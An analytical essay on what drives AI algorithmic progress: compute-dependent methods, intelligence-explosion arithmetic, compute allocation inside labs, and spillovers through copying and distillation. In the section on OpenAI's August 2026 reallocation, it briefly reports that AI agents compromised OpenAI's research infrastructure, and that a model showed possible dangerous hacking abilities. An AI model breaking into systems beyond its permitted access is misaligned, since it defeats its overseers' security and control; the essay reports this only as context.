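The measured rate of progress also depends on the algorithm used for comparison. Suppose a lab trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each with more compute than the last, without inventing anything new. Its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of Transformers without mixture of experts, so by the second measure it makes no progress. Comparisons between labs have the same problem. If two labs train the same Transformer but one uses ten times the compute, that lab's algorithms will look about 2.4 times as efficient as the other's when an analyst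 measures both against LSTMs.

### What innovations cost to find

A method can give most of its benefit at large scale and still take little compute to discover. Training all the models for the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 operations in total, which eight H100s could do in under four hours. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the design already reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 at that size, so its advantage was noticeable without a huge run, even though it grew later.

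The Transformer figure comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which catalogs 36 innovations used in the main training stage of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where an innovation's original paper gave enough detail, Barnett added up the operations in its experiments and recorded the capacity of the hardware. A few entries show how widely the compute requirements vary.

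| Innovation | Year | Operations | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| PTD-P (spreads training over many chips) | 2021 | negligible | 480 |
| FlashAttention (faster use of chip memory) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | not known |
| Multi-head latent attention (saves memory) | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | not known |
| Multi-token prediction (predicts several words at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | not known |

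Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computing operations to develop. Most of the nine do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could check the result without training a whole model. Several of the nine still needed a large cluster for a short time. Among the other 27, the operations used to develop a new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the hardware used roughly doubled each year. Computing performance per dollar improved only 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of this growth.

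Barnett examined whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by capping compute. About half of the innovations in the catalog would still have been possible under a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. Based on the catalog's entries, a little over a third would have been possible under both. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

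But the innovations that would have fit under the compute cap are mostly old. GPT-2's training took roughly 2 × 10^21 operations, and none of the eight innovations from 2024 would have fit under a cap of that size. One took 2.8 × 10^21 operations, and the other seven each took at least 6.6 × 10^22. The two DeepSeek innovations that took the most compute each used about 4% as much as the final run of DeepSeek-V3, if DeepSeek's chips worked at the rate assumed above.

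These experiments could have used less compute. Researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to economize, and under a cap they could run smaller experiments or stop poor ones sooner. But the catalog leaves out failed experiments and most of the later work to check that a method holds up at full size. It therefore gives a fairly good estimate of the compute needed to first show that an idea works, but not of the compute needed to decide whether to use that idea in a frontier model.

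### Testing the distinction directly

Sanderson and colleagues call a method compute-independent if it gives a similar gain at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but does little or even harms a model at low compute. They tested both kinds on two models built like GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the table, a number below 1 means the method wasted compute.

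| Method | Class | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (compares each word with only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory by sharing data) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

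The two compute-dependent methods improved with size, as predicted, but only to about break-even, so the experiments don't show that either method helps a large model. The combined gain from the "independent" methods fell by almost half in a model only about twice as large, so the gains at the two sizes were not very similar. Every run also stopped after 50,000 steps, while full training would take about 600,000.

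The savings for the compute-dependent methods don't fit the paper's other results either. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a clearly lower error than the baseline, so its saving should have been above 1 by the paper's definition. The true benefit of scale might be larger than the table suggests, but we can't tell how large from these numbers.

Josephson, a co-author, relies more on the history. From published results, the team estimated savings of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer, 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts and 4.8 to 7 times for sparse attention, compared with a factor of about 1.7 each for layer normalization and rotary embeddings. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent methods. On a logarithmic scale, the same estimates give 86% to 89%, close to the share that Gundlach and colleagues found. But the two studies don't strongly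 confirm each other, because the Transformer dominates both.

Josephson argues that a software intelligence explosion is harder to achieve because the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate". The Transformer is a poor example of this, since its inventors could see its large advantage even in small models. The Chinchilla rule is a better one, because it made almost no difference at small scale and the study behind it used about 10^23 operations. To know how much a shortage of large experiments slows research, we would need to know how many innovations are like the Chinchilla rule, and we can't infer that from the share of past gains that grew with scale.

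Davidson had earlier argued that researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hadn't slowed even though the world could run fewer experiments at frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab is now much larger than it used to be. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100s is tiny compared with a frontier run but probably large enough to reveal a promising method whose benefits depend on scale. Running 300 H100s for a week performs about 7 × 10^22 operations, or about 0.7% of a 10^25-operation run. If tests of this size are enough, a lab needs few frontier-sized runs but many smaller tests, and the size of those tests has to grow with its models.

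### Why more compute may not buy more near-frontier experiments

Suppose a lab's compute for experiments each year is ten times what its largest training run uses. If a near-frontier experiment uses 1% as much compute as that run, the lab can do 1,000 of them a year, or two for each of its 500 researchers. The next year, the lab doubles its researchers and quadruples both its experiment compute and the compute for its largest run. It can still do only 1,000 near-frontier experiments, because each now uses four times as much compute. Compute per researcher has doubled, but near-frontier experiments per researcher have fallen from two to one.

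Better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments a lab can run at a given fraction of its largest training run. Whitfill and Wu note that these algorithms make the experiments and the largest run more productive by the same factor. The lab can train last year's models with less compute, but an experiment 1% the size of its largest run still takes 1% of that run's compute.

The same arithmetic applies to two labs in the same year. If one has twice its rival's compute and trains models with twice as much, both can run the same number of near-frontier experiments. The richer lab's tests are twice as big, but for the hypothetical method in the first table, that raises the visible saving by only about 8%. The richer lab will have better models because it trains them with more compute, but it may not find better methods much faster. It could instead run twice as many tests of the size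 its rival uses, but each would be a smaller fraction of its own largest run.

A lab can run more near-frontier experiments when its final runs stop growing. OpenAI's experiment compute roughly tripled during 2025, while GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. Unless OpenAI trained something larger that it never released, it could run about three times as many near-frontier experiments at the end of the year as at the start. This could help explain why capabilities rose so quickly without much larger training runs, although better data could explain it too.

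The 1% threshold is only a convention, and a lab could run more experiments if smaller ones were informative enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) finds mixed evidence on whether experiments must grow in proportion to frontier runs. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and they may get better at it.

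The rate of discovery may rise even if the number of near-frontier experiments stays constant. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to spot as experiments grow. The made-up method saves a factor of 2.4 in a test at 1% of a 10^25 run and a factor of 4 at 1% of a 10^27 run, so a team that missed it in the smaller test might well find it in the larger one.

### Does measuring progress more often solve the problem?

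Davidson accepts that scale-dependent methods weaken the case for a software intelligence explosion but thinks the effect is probably small. Many models of an explosion depend on the ratio

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

where, in the simplest version, progress accelerates once AI has automated the research if r is above 1. Suppose researchers discover the made-up method when training runs take 10^22 operations, and their lab then scales up to 10^25. The saving rises from 1.8 to 4.0. Anyone who compares the latest model with the methods used before the discovery will credit the researchers with the full factor of 4. During a software intelligence explosion, compute would stay roughly constant and the saving would remain near 1.8, so an r based on the factor of 4 would be too high.

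But Davidson guesses that AI companies compare each new model with their own recent methods, perhaps every few months. If training compute triples in a year, the made-up method's saving grows by only 13% between one annual comparison and the next, or 3% between quarterly ones. After that, the method is part of the baseline, so further growth in its saving no longer counts as algorithmic progress. This avoids much of the problem Gundlach and colleagues raised with the choice of reference algorithm. A lab that kept scaling up the same design would correctly measure no progress.

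The size of the remaining error depends on how close r is to 1. In another of Davidson's made-up examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company used its 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. Measuring the gain at the smaller scale lowers the logarithmic growth rate by about 24%.

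Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. A 24% reduction would take the lowest from 1.2 to 0.9, which implies a slowdown instead of an explosion. With quarterly comparisons and discoveries spread evenly over the year, the error would shrink to about 7%, and the lowest estimate would fall only to 1.1. So Davidson's argument works fairly well if labs measure every few months, and less well if they measure once a year.

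Published estimates of r rely on historical records covering many years and many developers rather than on comparisons like these, but the choice of reference algorithm can still distort the result. Davidson is guessing how companies calculate their private figures, and he asks them to publish the data needed to check. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), he and James Tillman also discuss the case for making such data public.

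Even perfect measurement would miss the effect of scale on discovery. In the 2025–26 example, the corrected calculation uses a model trained with the new methods at the old scale. But the company found those methods during a year when its experiments were growing. If some of them showed no benefit in smaller tests, part of the 2.5-fold gain also depended on growing compute. The rising compute use in Barnett's catalog suggests that this part could be substantial, although researchers may also have used more chips because they had them.

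Better algorithms might make up for some of the missing scale. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and a more efficient algorithm can produce such a model without more chips. Methods that depend on a model's ability could become useful this way, but those that depend on the number of operations would still need more compute. To find out how common each kind is, a lab could cap the size of one team's experiments for a year or two while the rest of the lab scaled up, then compare the methods the two groups found.

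## How a lab divides compute among researchers and projects

Two labs with equally good researchers and the same number of chips can make very different amounts of progress, because progress also depends on who gets the chips. An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be.

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and 100 units of experiment compute, and each person's output is their skill multiplied by the square root of their compute, so quadrupling someone's compute only doubles their output. If everyone has a skill of 1 and gets one unit, the lab's output is 100. Now suppose ten people get 9.1 units each and the other ninety get 0.1 each. The ten produce about 30 and the ninety about 28, so the lab's output falls by about two-fifths even though its total compute is unchanged.

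If the ten are five times as skilled as their colleagues, however, the unequal split produces about 179, compared with 140 for equal shares. The best possible split gives each of the ten 7.4 units and everyone else 0.3 each, and produces about 184. But if the lab mistakenly gives the large shares to ten ordinary researchers, output falls to 71.

| Who gets the compute | Everyone equally skilled | Ten people five times as skilled |
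|---|---|---|
| One unit each | 100 | 140 |
| 9.1 units for each of ten people, 0.1 for the rest | 59 | 179 if the ten are the skilled ones, 71 if none are |
| Best split | 100 | 184 |

Compute per researcher averages one unit in every case, so you can't tell from the average which split a lab has chosen. Yet output varies by a factor of 2.6 in the right-hand column. A lab that kept the worst of those splits would need 6.7 times as much compute to match the output of the best one.

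Unequal shares save compute if they follow skill, but waste it if they follow seniority or internal politics. The lab also has to judge skill fairly accurately. In this example, the unequal split beats equal shares only if at least seven of the ten large shares go to researchers who are among the best ten. The differences in skill have to be large, too. If the best ten were only twice as skilled as the rest, giving them 9.1 units each would produce a total output of 89, compared with 110 from equal shares. They would have to be three times as skilled for the two splits to produce the same output.

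### How much researchers differ

The median guess in a survey of eight AI researchers, which Davidson cited for Forethought, was a sixfold speed-up, which suggests differences of roughly this size. But that figure compares the single best employee with the median one, and the top tenth of the staff would be less exceptional. If skill follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the best employee is the best of 500, the top tenth are about three times as productive as the rest. The 9.1-unit split would then gain nothing over equal shares even if the lab chose perfectly, and the best split would gain only about a tenth.

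In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure one part of research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. They wrote eight new research tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. A researcher, either a person or an AI model, describes each experiment in words. An AI coder then writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time. Because every researcher has the same coder and hardware, differences in the final score should mostly come from the choice of experiments.

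Jaffe and Sherburn express taste as a multiplier on compute. Someone who needs 20 hours to reach a score that takes an expert 40 has twice the expert's taste. In the worked example, output grows with the square root of compute, so being five times as skilled has the same effect as 25 times the compute. A twofold multiplier therefore corresponds to only about 1.4 times the skill.

The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. Each was paid to read about the field for several hours before attempting a task. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn report a large variance in the experts' performance but don't give a single number for it. Each expert made only one attempt, so the data could hardly distinguish a better researcher from a luckier run.

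GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03, while the best AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The experts needed about 7% of the compute that OpenAI's o1 used to reach the same score. The AI models vary much more than real employees do, since no lab would hire a researcher as weak as o1 is at these tasks. But the results show that bad choices can waste most of a compute budget even when the code is sound.

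These results also give a rough check on the square root. o1's score was 22% of the experts' final improvement over a naive solution, so the experts got 22% of their gain from 7% of their compute. A square root would predict 26%. In the same comparison for GPT-5.2, the experts got 70% of their gain from 28% of their compute, compared with a predicted 53%. Returns to compute on these tasks seem to diminish about as fast as in the example, or somewhat faster, although both figures are averages over very different tasks.

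Some of the experts' skill came from simple habits. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, twice as many as Opus 5.5, and typically changed one thing at a time. They also saved compute by canceling more than five experiments per attempt, while Opus 5.5 canceled between one and two.

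Longer reasoning also cut the experiment compute that Claude Opus 5.0 needed by more than half, with its multiplier rising from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest. This supports the view that skilled labor can replace a good deal of compute, at least in experiments that fit on one chip.

These tasks leave out some of what makes frontier research hard. Every task came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drops were not statistically significant. Jaffe and Sherburn also assigned the problems, whereas a lab's managers mostly have to decide which problems deserve compute.

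Judging which projects deserve compute seems to be hard even for experienced people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers which of two research proposals was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test kept only judgments they were very confident in. Even so, the estimated human agreement was 77%, where guessing would give 50%. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so the researchers could also have agreed on the wrong one. A lab that divides compute by judging proposals will probably make many mistakes, even if everyone involved judges in good faith.

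### How OpenAI and Google allocate chips

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called allocating chips there "pain and suffering", and that chips are scarce even for researchers at Nvidia. None of the big labs publishes its rules for sharing compute, so outsiders rely mainly on accounts from current and former employees. These are often people who didn't get what they asked for, so their accounts probably make allocation look worse than it is.

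*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI reset each team's compute budget every quarter, and that researchers could request extra "flex" compute for projects that came up in between. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised a new team called Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. About six sources told Kahn that the team never got close to that share and that executives routinely refused its flex requests.

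Part of the trouble was that nobody had defined the promise, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The team also lost the support of Ilya Sutskever, its co-leader and OpenAI's chief scientist. He had voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and stopped playing a role in the team's work after Altman returned. The sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough "political capital" to argue successfully for the team's compute. Most of them said access got worse after the dispute, but one disagreed and said the problems had existed from the start. The team published some research, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

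If those sources are right, the team's share depended partly on who was asking, which is the wasteful kind of inequality in the worked example. But OpenAI's leaders may also have thought that other teams would use the chips better, and refused requests alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

By early 2026, OpenAI researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times report based on accounts from ten current and former employees. People close to the company said that researchers outside language models often had their requests refused, or got too little compute to find out whether their ideas worked. Granting too little compute may be worse for the lab than refusing a request, because an inconclusive experiment still uses chips and researchers'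 time.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, disputed this account, saying that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Both accounts could be accurate, since foundational research on language models would count towards the majority Chen described. A few projects can also receive nearly all the compute even when there are hundreds of them.

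The same report describes a dispute between two senior scientists at OpenAI. Jerry Tworek, who had led its work on reasoning models, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it had already learned. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his appeals for more compute and staff. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, disagreed with his approach and thought the company's existing language-model design was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026. Backing researchers with strong records would have favored him, but backing the most promising direction required OpenAI to decide whose judgment to trust. Whether the refusal was a good use of compute depends on how well his idea would have worked.

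Google's researchers compete for compute with paying customers as well as with each other. The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, describes how Andrew Dai, a researcher in Google's AI lab, photographed a board game and found that Gemini couldn't make sense of the pictures. He wanted to build a model that understood images better, but concluded that he would never get enough compute at Google, and left. Other current and former employees said that chips went mostly to high-priority projects such as improving Gemini. According to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*, Google did not dispute this account but pointed out that the whole industry is short of compute.

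Dai's idea concerned a weakness in Google's main model, so it was relevant to the company's central work. But one departure can't show that Google chose badly. Any lab without enough chips to pursue all its good ideas has to turn some down, and a researcher who leaves to pursue a rejected idea may be right or wrong about it.

Google also has to choose between selling chip time and using it for research. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips*, citing CNBC, reports that some Google researchers are frustrated that they can't get chips for ambitious projects while Google Cloud sells the same chips to outsiders, including Anthropic. SemiAnalysis thinks Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian probably won an internal battle for more control over how Google allocates compute. This is an inference by a firm that is openly pessimistic about DeepMind, but if it is correct, DeepMind's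 compute for experiments could shrink relative to its rivals' even while Google's fleet grows.

### Many experiments at once or a few large ones

In the worked example, even a tenth of a unit of compute produces some output, which is unrealistic for projects that need a minimum amount of compute. If a method's benefit appears only in a test that takes 20 units, a lab that gives each researcher one unit will never find it unless they pool their shares, however skilled they are.

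Google seems to have had trouble concentrating its compute on one large project around the time OpenAI was building GPT-3. David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI before co-leading the research group Google Brain, described the problem in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. Brain had an internal market in which researchers spent credits on chips, at prices set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to run theirs. Luan had worried that Google would build a model like GPT-3 first, because it had far more compute, had invented the Transformer, and employed Noam Shazeer, who was already talking about models with a trillion parameters. He thinks Google would have beaten OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half of its chips.

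OpenAI concentrated its people and chips on a few big projects instead. Luan had helped set that strategy and was running his own startup by the time of the interview, so he had reasons to tell the story this way. Still, his account describes a plausible case of a lab with less compute beating one with more because of how each divided its compute. It also shows that spreading compute evenly is a choice with drawbacks, even if it seems fair.

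An early internal OpenAI email argues more generally for concentrating compute. It attributes 95% of progress to running one big experiment quickly, rather than many experiments in parallel. According to the email, a large cluster had once been useful only for running many experiments, so a university lab could compete with Google. Then researchers learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of chips, which let them run one 100 times larger in about the same time. As a result, the smallest cluster a lab needed to stay competitive grew 10- to 100-fold. The 95% figure was a judgment, not a measurement, and it dates from a time when hundreds of chips was considered a large number.

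Running each experiment faster helps because researchers can use its result to choose the next one. Suppose a team has 1,000 chips for ten days and wants to run ten experiments, each of which takes 1,000 chip-days. It could run all ten at once on 100 chips each and get every result on the tenth day. Or it could give all 1,000 chips to one experiment at a time and get a result every day. Both plans use the same compute, but the second gives the team nine chances to change what it runs next.

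The second plan also has drawbacks. If communication between the chips cut their useful time from 60% to 40%, as in Byrnes's example, each experiment would take a day and a half, and the team would finish only six in ten days. Running experiments side by side is also better when the results don't affect what to try next, as when a team tests ten settings of the same method. While one team has the whole cluster, everyone else waits, so the lab depends heavily on the judgment of whoever chose that team.

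Jaffe and Sherburn make the same distinction about their own measurements. Each attempt used one chip and ran one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching a score in half the time on the same hardware, not in the same time on half the hardware. A researcher with excellent taste might therefore gain a lot from faster experiments but fairly little from running more of them at once, because good taste is partly a matter of reacting to results. Labs that want to reward taste may do better to give their best people priority in the queue than to give them more chips for longer.

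### OpenAI's reallocation in August 2026

In the summer of 2026, security concerns kept OpenAI from using some of its compute as planned, and it published figures on what happened. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its reinforcement learning depended on. Training compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to new restrictions. On August 7, OpenAI imposed further limits because of early evidence that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, and researchers could use Astra only in more secure environments.

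Over the following week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of the compute in the workloads OpenAI analyzed fell from about a quarter before August 7 to about a tenth a week later, while the total for those workloads fell by only around 2%.

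So researchers had other experiments ready to run and could move most of the chips to them within days. This fits the reports of long queues for compute. It also suggests that a rule restricting one model does not reduce a lab's research compute much if researchers can use the same chips for other models. July was different because the shutdown affected reinforcement learning as a whole, so researchers had fewer other uses for the chips.

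The new rules may not be the only reason the allocation changed, though. Other workloads might have been growing anyway as teams recovered from the July shutdown. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the compute for Astra-class experiments went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures. The chips reassigned in August may therefore have come largely from those tests, so the episode doesn't show how readily OpenAI could replace ordinary research on its best model. The figures also cover only reinforcement learning over one week.

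OpenAI gave no figures for what the redirected experiments produced. Suppose, as in the worked example, that the output of each group of experiments grows with the square root of its compute. If a chip used for Astra had produced as much as a chip used for other models before the shift, the shift would have cut total output by about 3%. If it had produced five times as much, the loss would have been about 20%, with almost exactly the same number of chips in use.

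## How discoveries spread from one lab to another

However well a lab divides its compute, it will use some of it to find results that another lab already has. The leading labs build similar models and keep most of their findings secret, so they probably run many of the same experiments. If three labs each use 1,000 chip-days to learn that a method doesn't work, the field has used 3,000 chip-days to learn what one lab could have shown with 1,000. Labs probably repeat failures more often than successes, because nobody announces failures, while successes eventually show up in released models. In China, even more companies may be repeating each other's work. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, while the US frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

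Discoveries improve the results of labs that didn't pay for them, which economists call a spillover. Spillovers weaken the link between a lab's spending and its results, though they don't waste compute. They can also reduce total research in the long run, since a lab has less reason to pay for discoveries that its rivals can copy.

### Two labs that copy each other

Suppose lab A has four times as much compute as lab B and equally good researchers. If output grows with the square root of compute, A makes twice as many discoveries as B, say eight a year to B's four. Suppose also that each discovery makes a lab's algorithms 10% more efficient, and that the two labs never make the same discovery. The table compares the case where both labs keep their discoveries secret with the case where each learns of the other's after six months.

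| End of year | Discoveries in use without copying (A, B) | A's efficiency relative to B's | Discoveries in use with copying (A, B) | A's efficiency relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 4 | 1.46 | 10, 8 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 16, 8 | 2.14 | 22, 20 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 24, 12 | 3.14 | 34, 32 | 1.21 |

With copying, the gap stops growing after six months. Both labs then add 12 discoveries a year, which makes their algorithms about three times as efficient each year, even though A still has four times the compute. A's lead stays at two discoveries, or two months of progress. This lead equals the difference between the number of discoveries each lab makes itself per year, multiplied by the delay in years, (8 − 4) × 0.5. If the delay fell to three months, A would need nine times B's compute, instead of four, to keep the same lead.

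Repeated work slows both labs. If lab A made eight discoveries a year and lab B made four, but two of B's were ones that A also made, the labs would add 10 different discoveries a year between them instead of 12.

A also has to copy B to stay ahead. If it ignored B's discoveries, B would catch up after one year and then overtake it, because B would have its own discoveries as well as most of A's. Perfect copying would make their algorithms equal, but A could still train better models because it has more chips.

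### How a discovery gets out

When a lab publishes a method, labs of every size can use it. Epoch AI gives two examples from DeepSeek: multi-head latent attention, which saves memory, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Many Chinese labs also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now build products on these models.

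A rough description of a discovery can be enough for another lab to start reproducing it. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, months before it published the details. Knowing only the outline of the design, a small academic team built its own version, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and took about half as much compute to train. Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 still made better use of its compute.

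Researchers who change employers can pass on what publications leave out, including which ideas failed. Outsiders can't measure how much knowledge spreads this way, but it may help richer labs more because they offer higher salaries. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, roughly a twofold difference after adjusting for local prices. Some researchers leave rich labs for poorer ones, such as the French company Mistral AI. Others may take knowledge illegally. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

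A product announcement can help rivals even if it doesn't explain how the product works. After OpenAI released o1, other labs knew that reasoning models worked and could concentrate their experiments on them. Several released their own within months. According to hearsay reported by Epoch AI, Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time earlier, so the actual gap between the two labs would have been longer.

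DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the best-known of these later models. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that the extra training in reasoning used little compute. If the whole field's efficiency was improving tenfold a year, the four months between the two models would account for a factor of about two in this tenfold gap. Neither estimate includes earlier experiments, so the comparison leaves out the compute DeepSeek saved by not having to find out whether the approach worked, which may have been its largest saving.

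### Training on a rival's outputs

A lab can also ask a rival's model questions and train its own model on the answers. People usually call this distillation, although the word originally meant training on the probabilities a model assigns to every possible output. The lab gets some of the benefit of its rival's research without learning the methods behind it.

Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Just Security. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's figure of over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax alone. At roughly 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per exchange, MiniMax would have collected 130 billion tokens, more than 30 times as many as DeepSeek used to pass R1's reasoning abilities on to smaller models.

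One of those smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on a science exam and by multiple orders of magnitude on a set of mathematics problems. Because the saving varies so much between tests, these results are a poor guide to the saving for general ability. Olmo 3, an open model tested more broadly, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but only part of that gain came from distillation. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities.

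According to a September 2026 advisory from three US government agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI), distillation is the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. But the advisory lists GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. Both came out more than five months after R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*).

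If US labs block rivals from training on their models' outputs, they may slow those rivals less than they hope. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so a lab doesn't need outputs from Claude or GPT. But a lab that trains on another model's answers will probably still need to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

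### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI considered whether a lab with a tenth of the frontier's compute could compete by using it more efficiently. Smaller Chinese labs were at least that far behind, with Anthropic spending over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A lab with less compute could innovate faster than its rivals, replicate their innovations, or train on their models' outputs, which is called distillation. Replication and distillation mainly help it catch up, so it would have to innovate to take the lead. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than its rivals. If both labs adopt a method that halves the compute they need, one still has ten times as much as the other.

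Epoch AI doubts that compute-poor labs innovate faster, since richer labs can run more experiments, pay higher salaries and gain more from methods that favor large runs. Copying also takes time. A lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept improving its own. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to do their own research.

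Epoch AI also cites an economics paper which found that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor stand-in for algorithmic efficiency, but if the same relationship held over a tenfold increase in the other firms' spending, the firm's value would only about double.

Distillation is the only one of these approaches that Epoch AI expects to help compute-poor labs much more than compute-rich ones. It guesses that distillation shrinks the gap severalfold but doesn't close it. For instance, a threefold saving would turn a tenfold disadvantage into a 3.3-fold one. Epoch AI says its evidence is limited, and it doesn't rule out that another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could close the rest of the gap.

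The strongest reason to expect more from labs with little compute is that scarcity may improve their research. Brendan Burke, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, says Chinese labs found ways to run attention, the mechanism that relates each piece of a text to the others, with about a tenth of the calculations. He thinks they looked for these methods because they couldn't simply use more chips. Epoch AI partly agrees, because a failed gamble wastes less when the training run is small.

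These innovations also help richer labs. mtslive writes in *America First* that several techniques pioneered by Chinese labs have become central to US labs' models. If so, DeepSeek's scores understate what its research has contributed, because that research also raises its rivals' scores. Such copying also makes it harder for DeepSeek to turn a good idea into a lasting lead.

### The gap between Chinese and US models

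Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed US ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The two-lab example predicts a fairly steady lag like this when labs copy each other. But the lag could also mean that the ratio between the two countries' compute stayed about the same, and Epoch AI weakly guesses that it did.

Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models in 2026 differ widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that it "has closed almost completely", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's. CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. China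 Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October.

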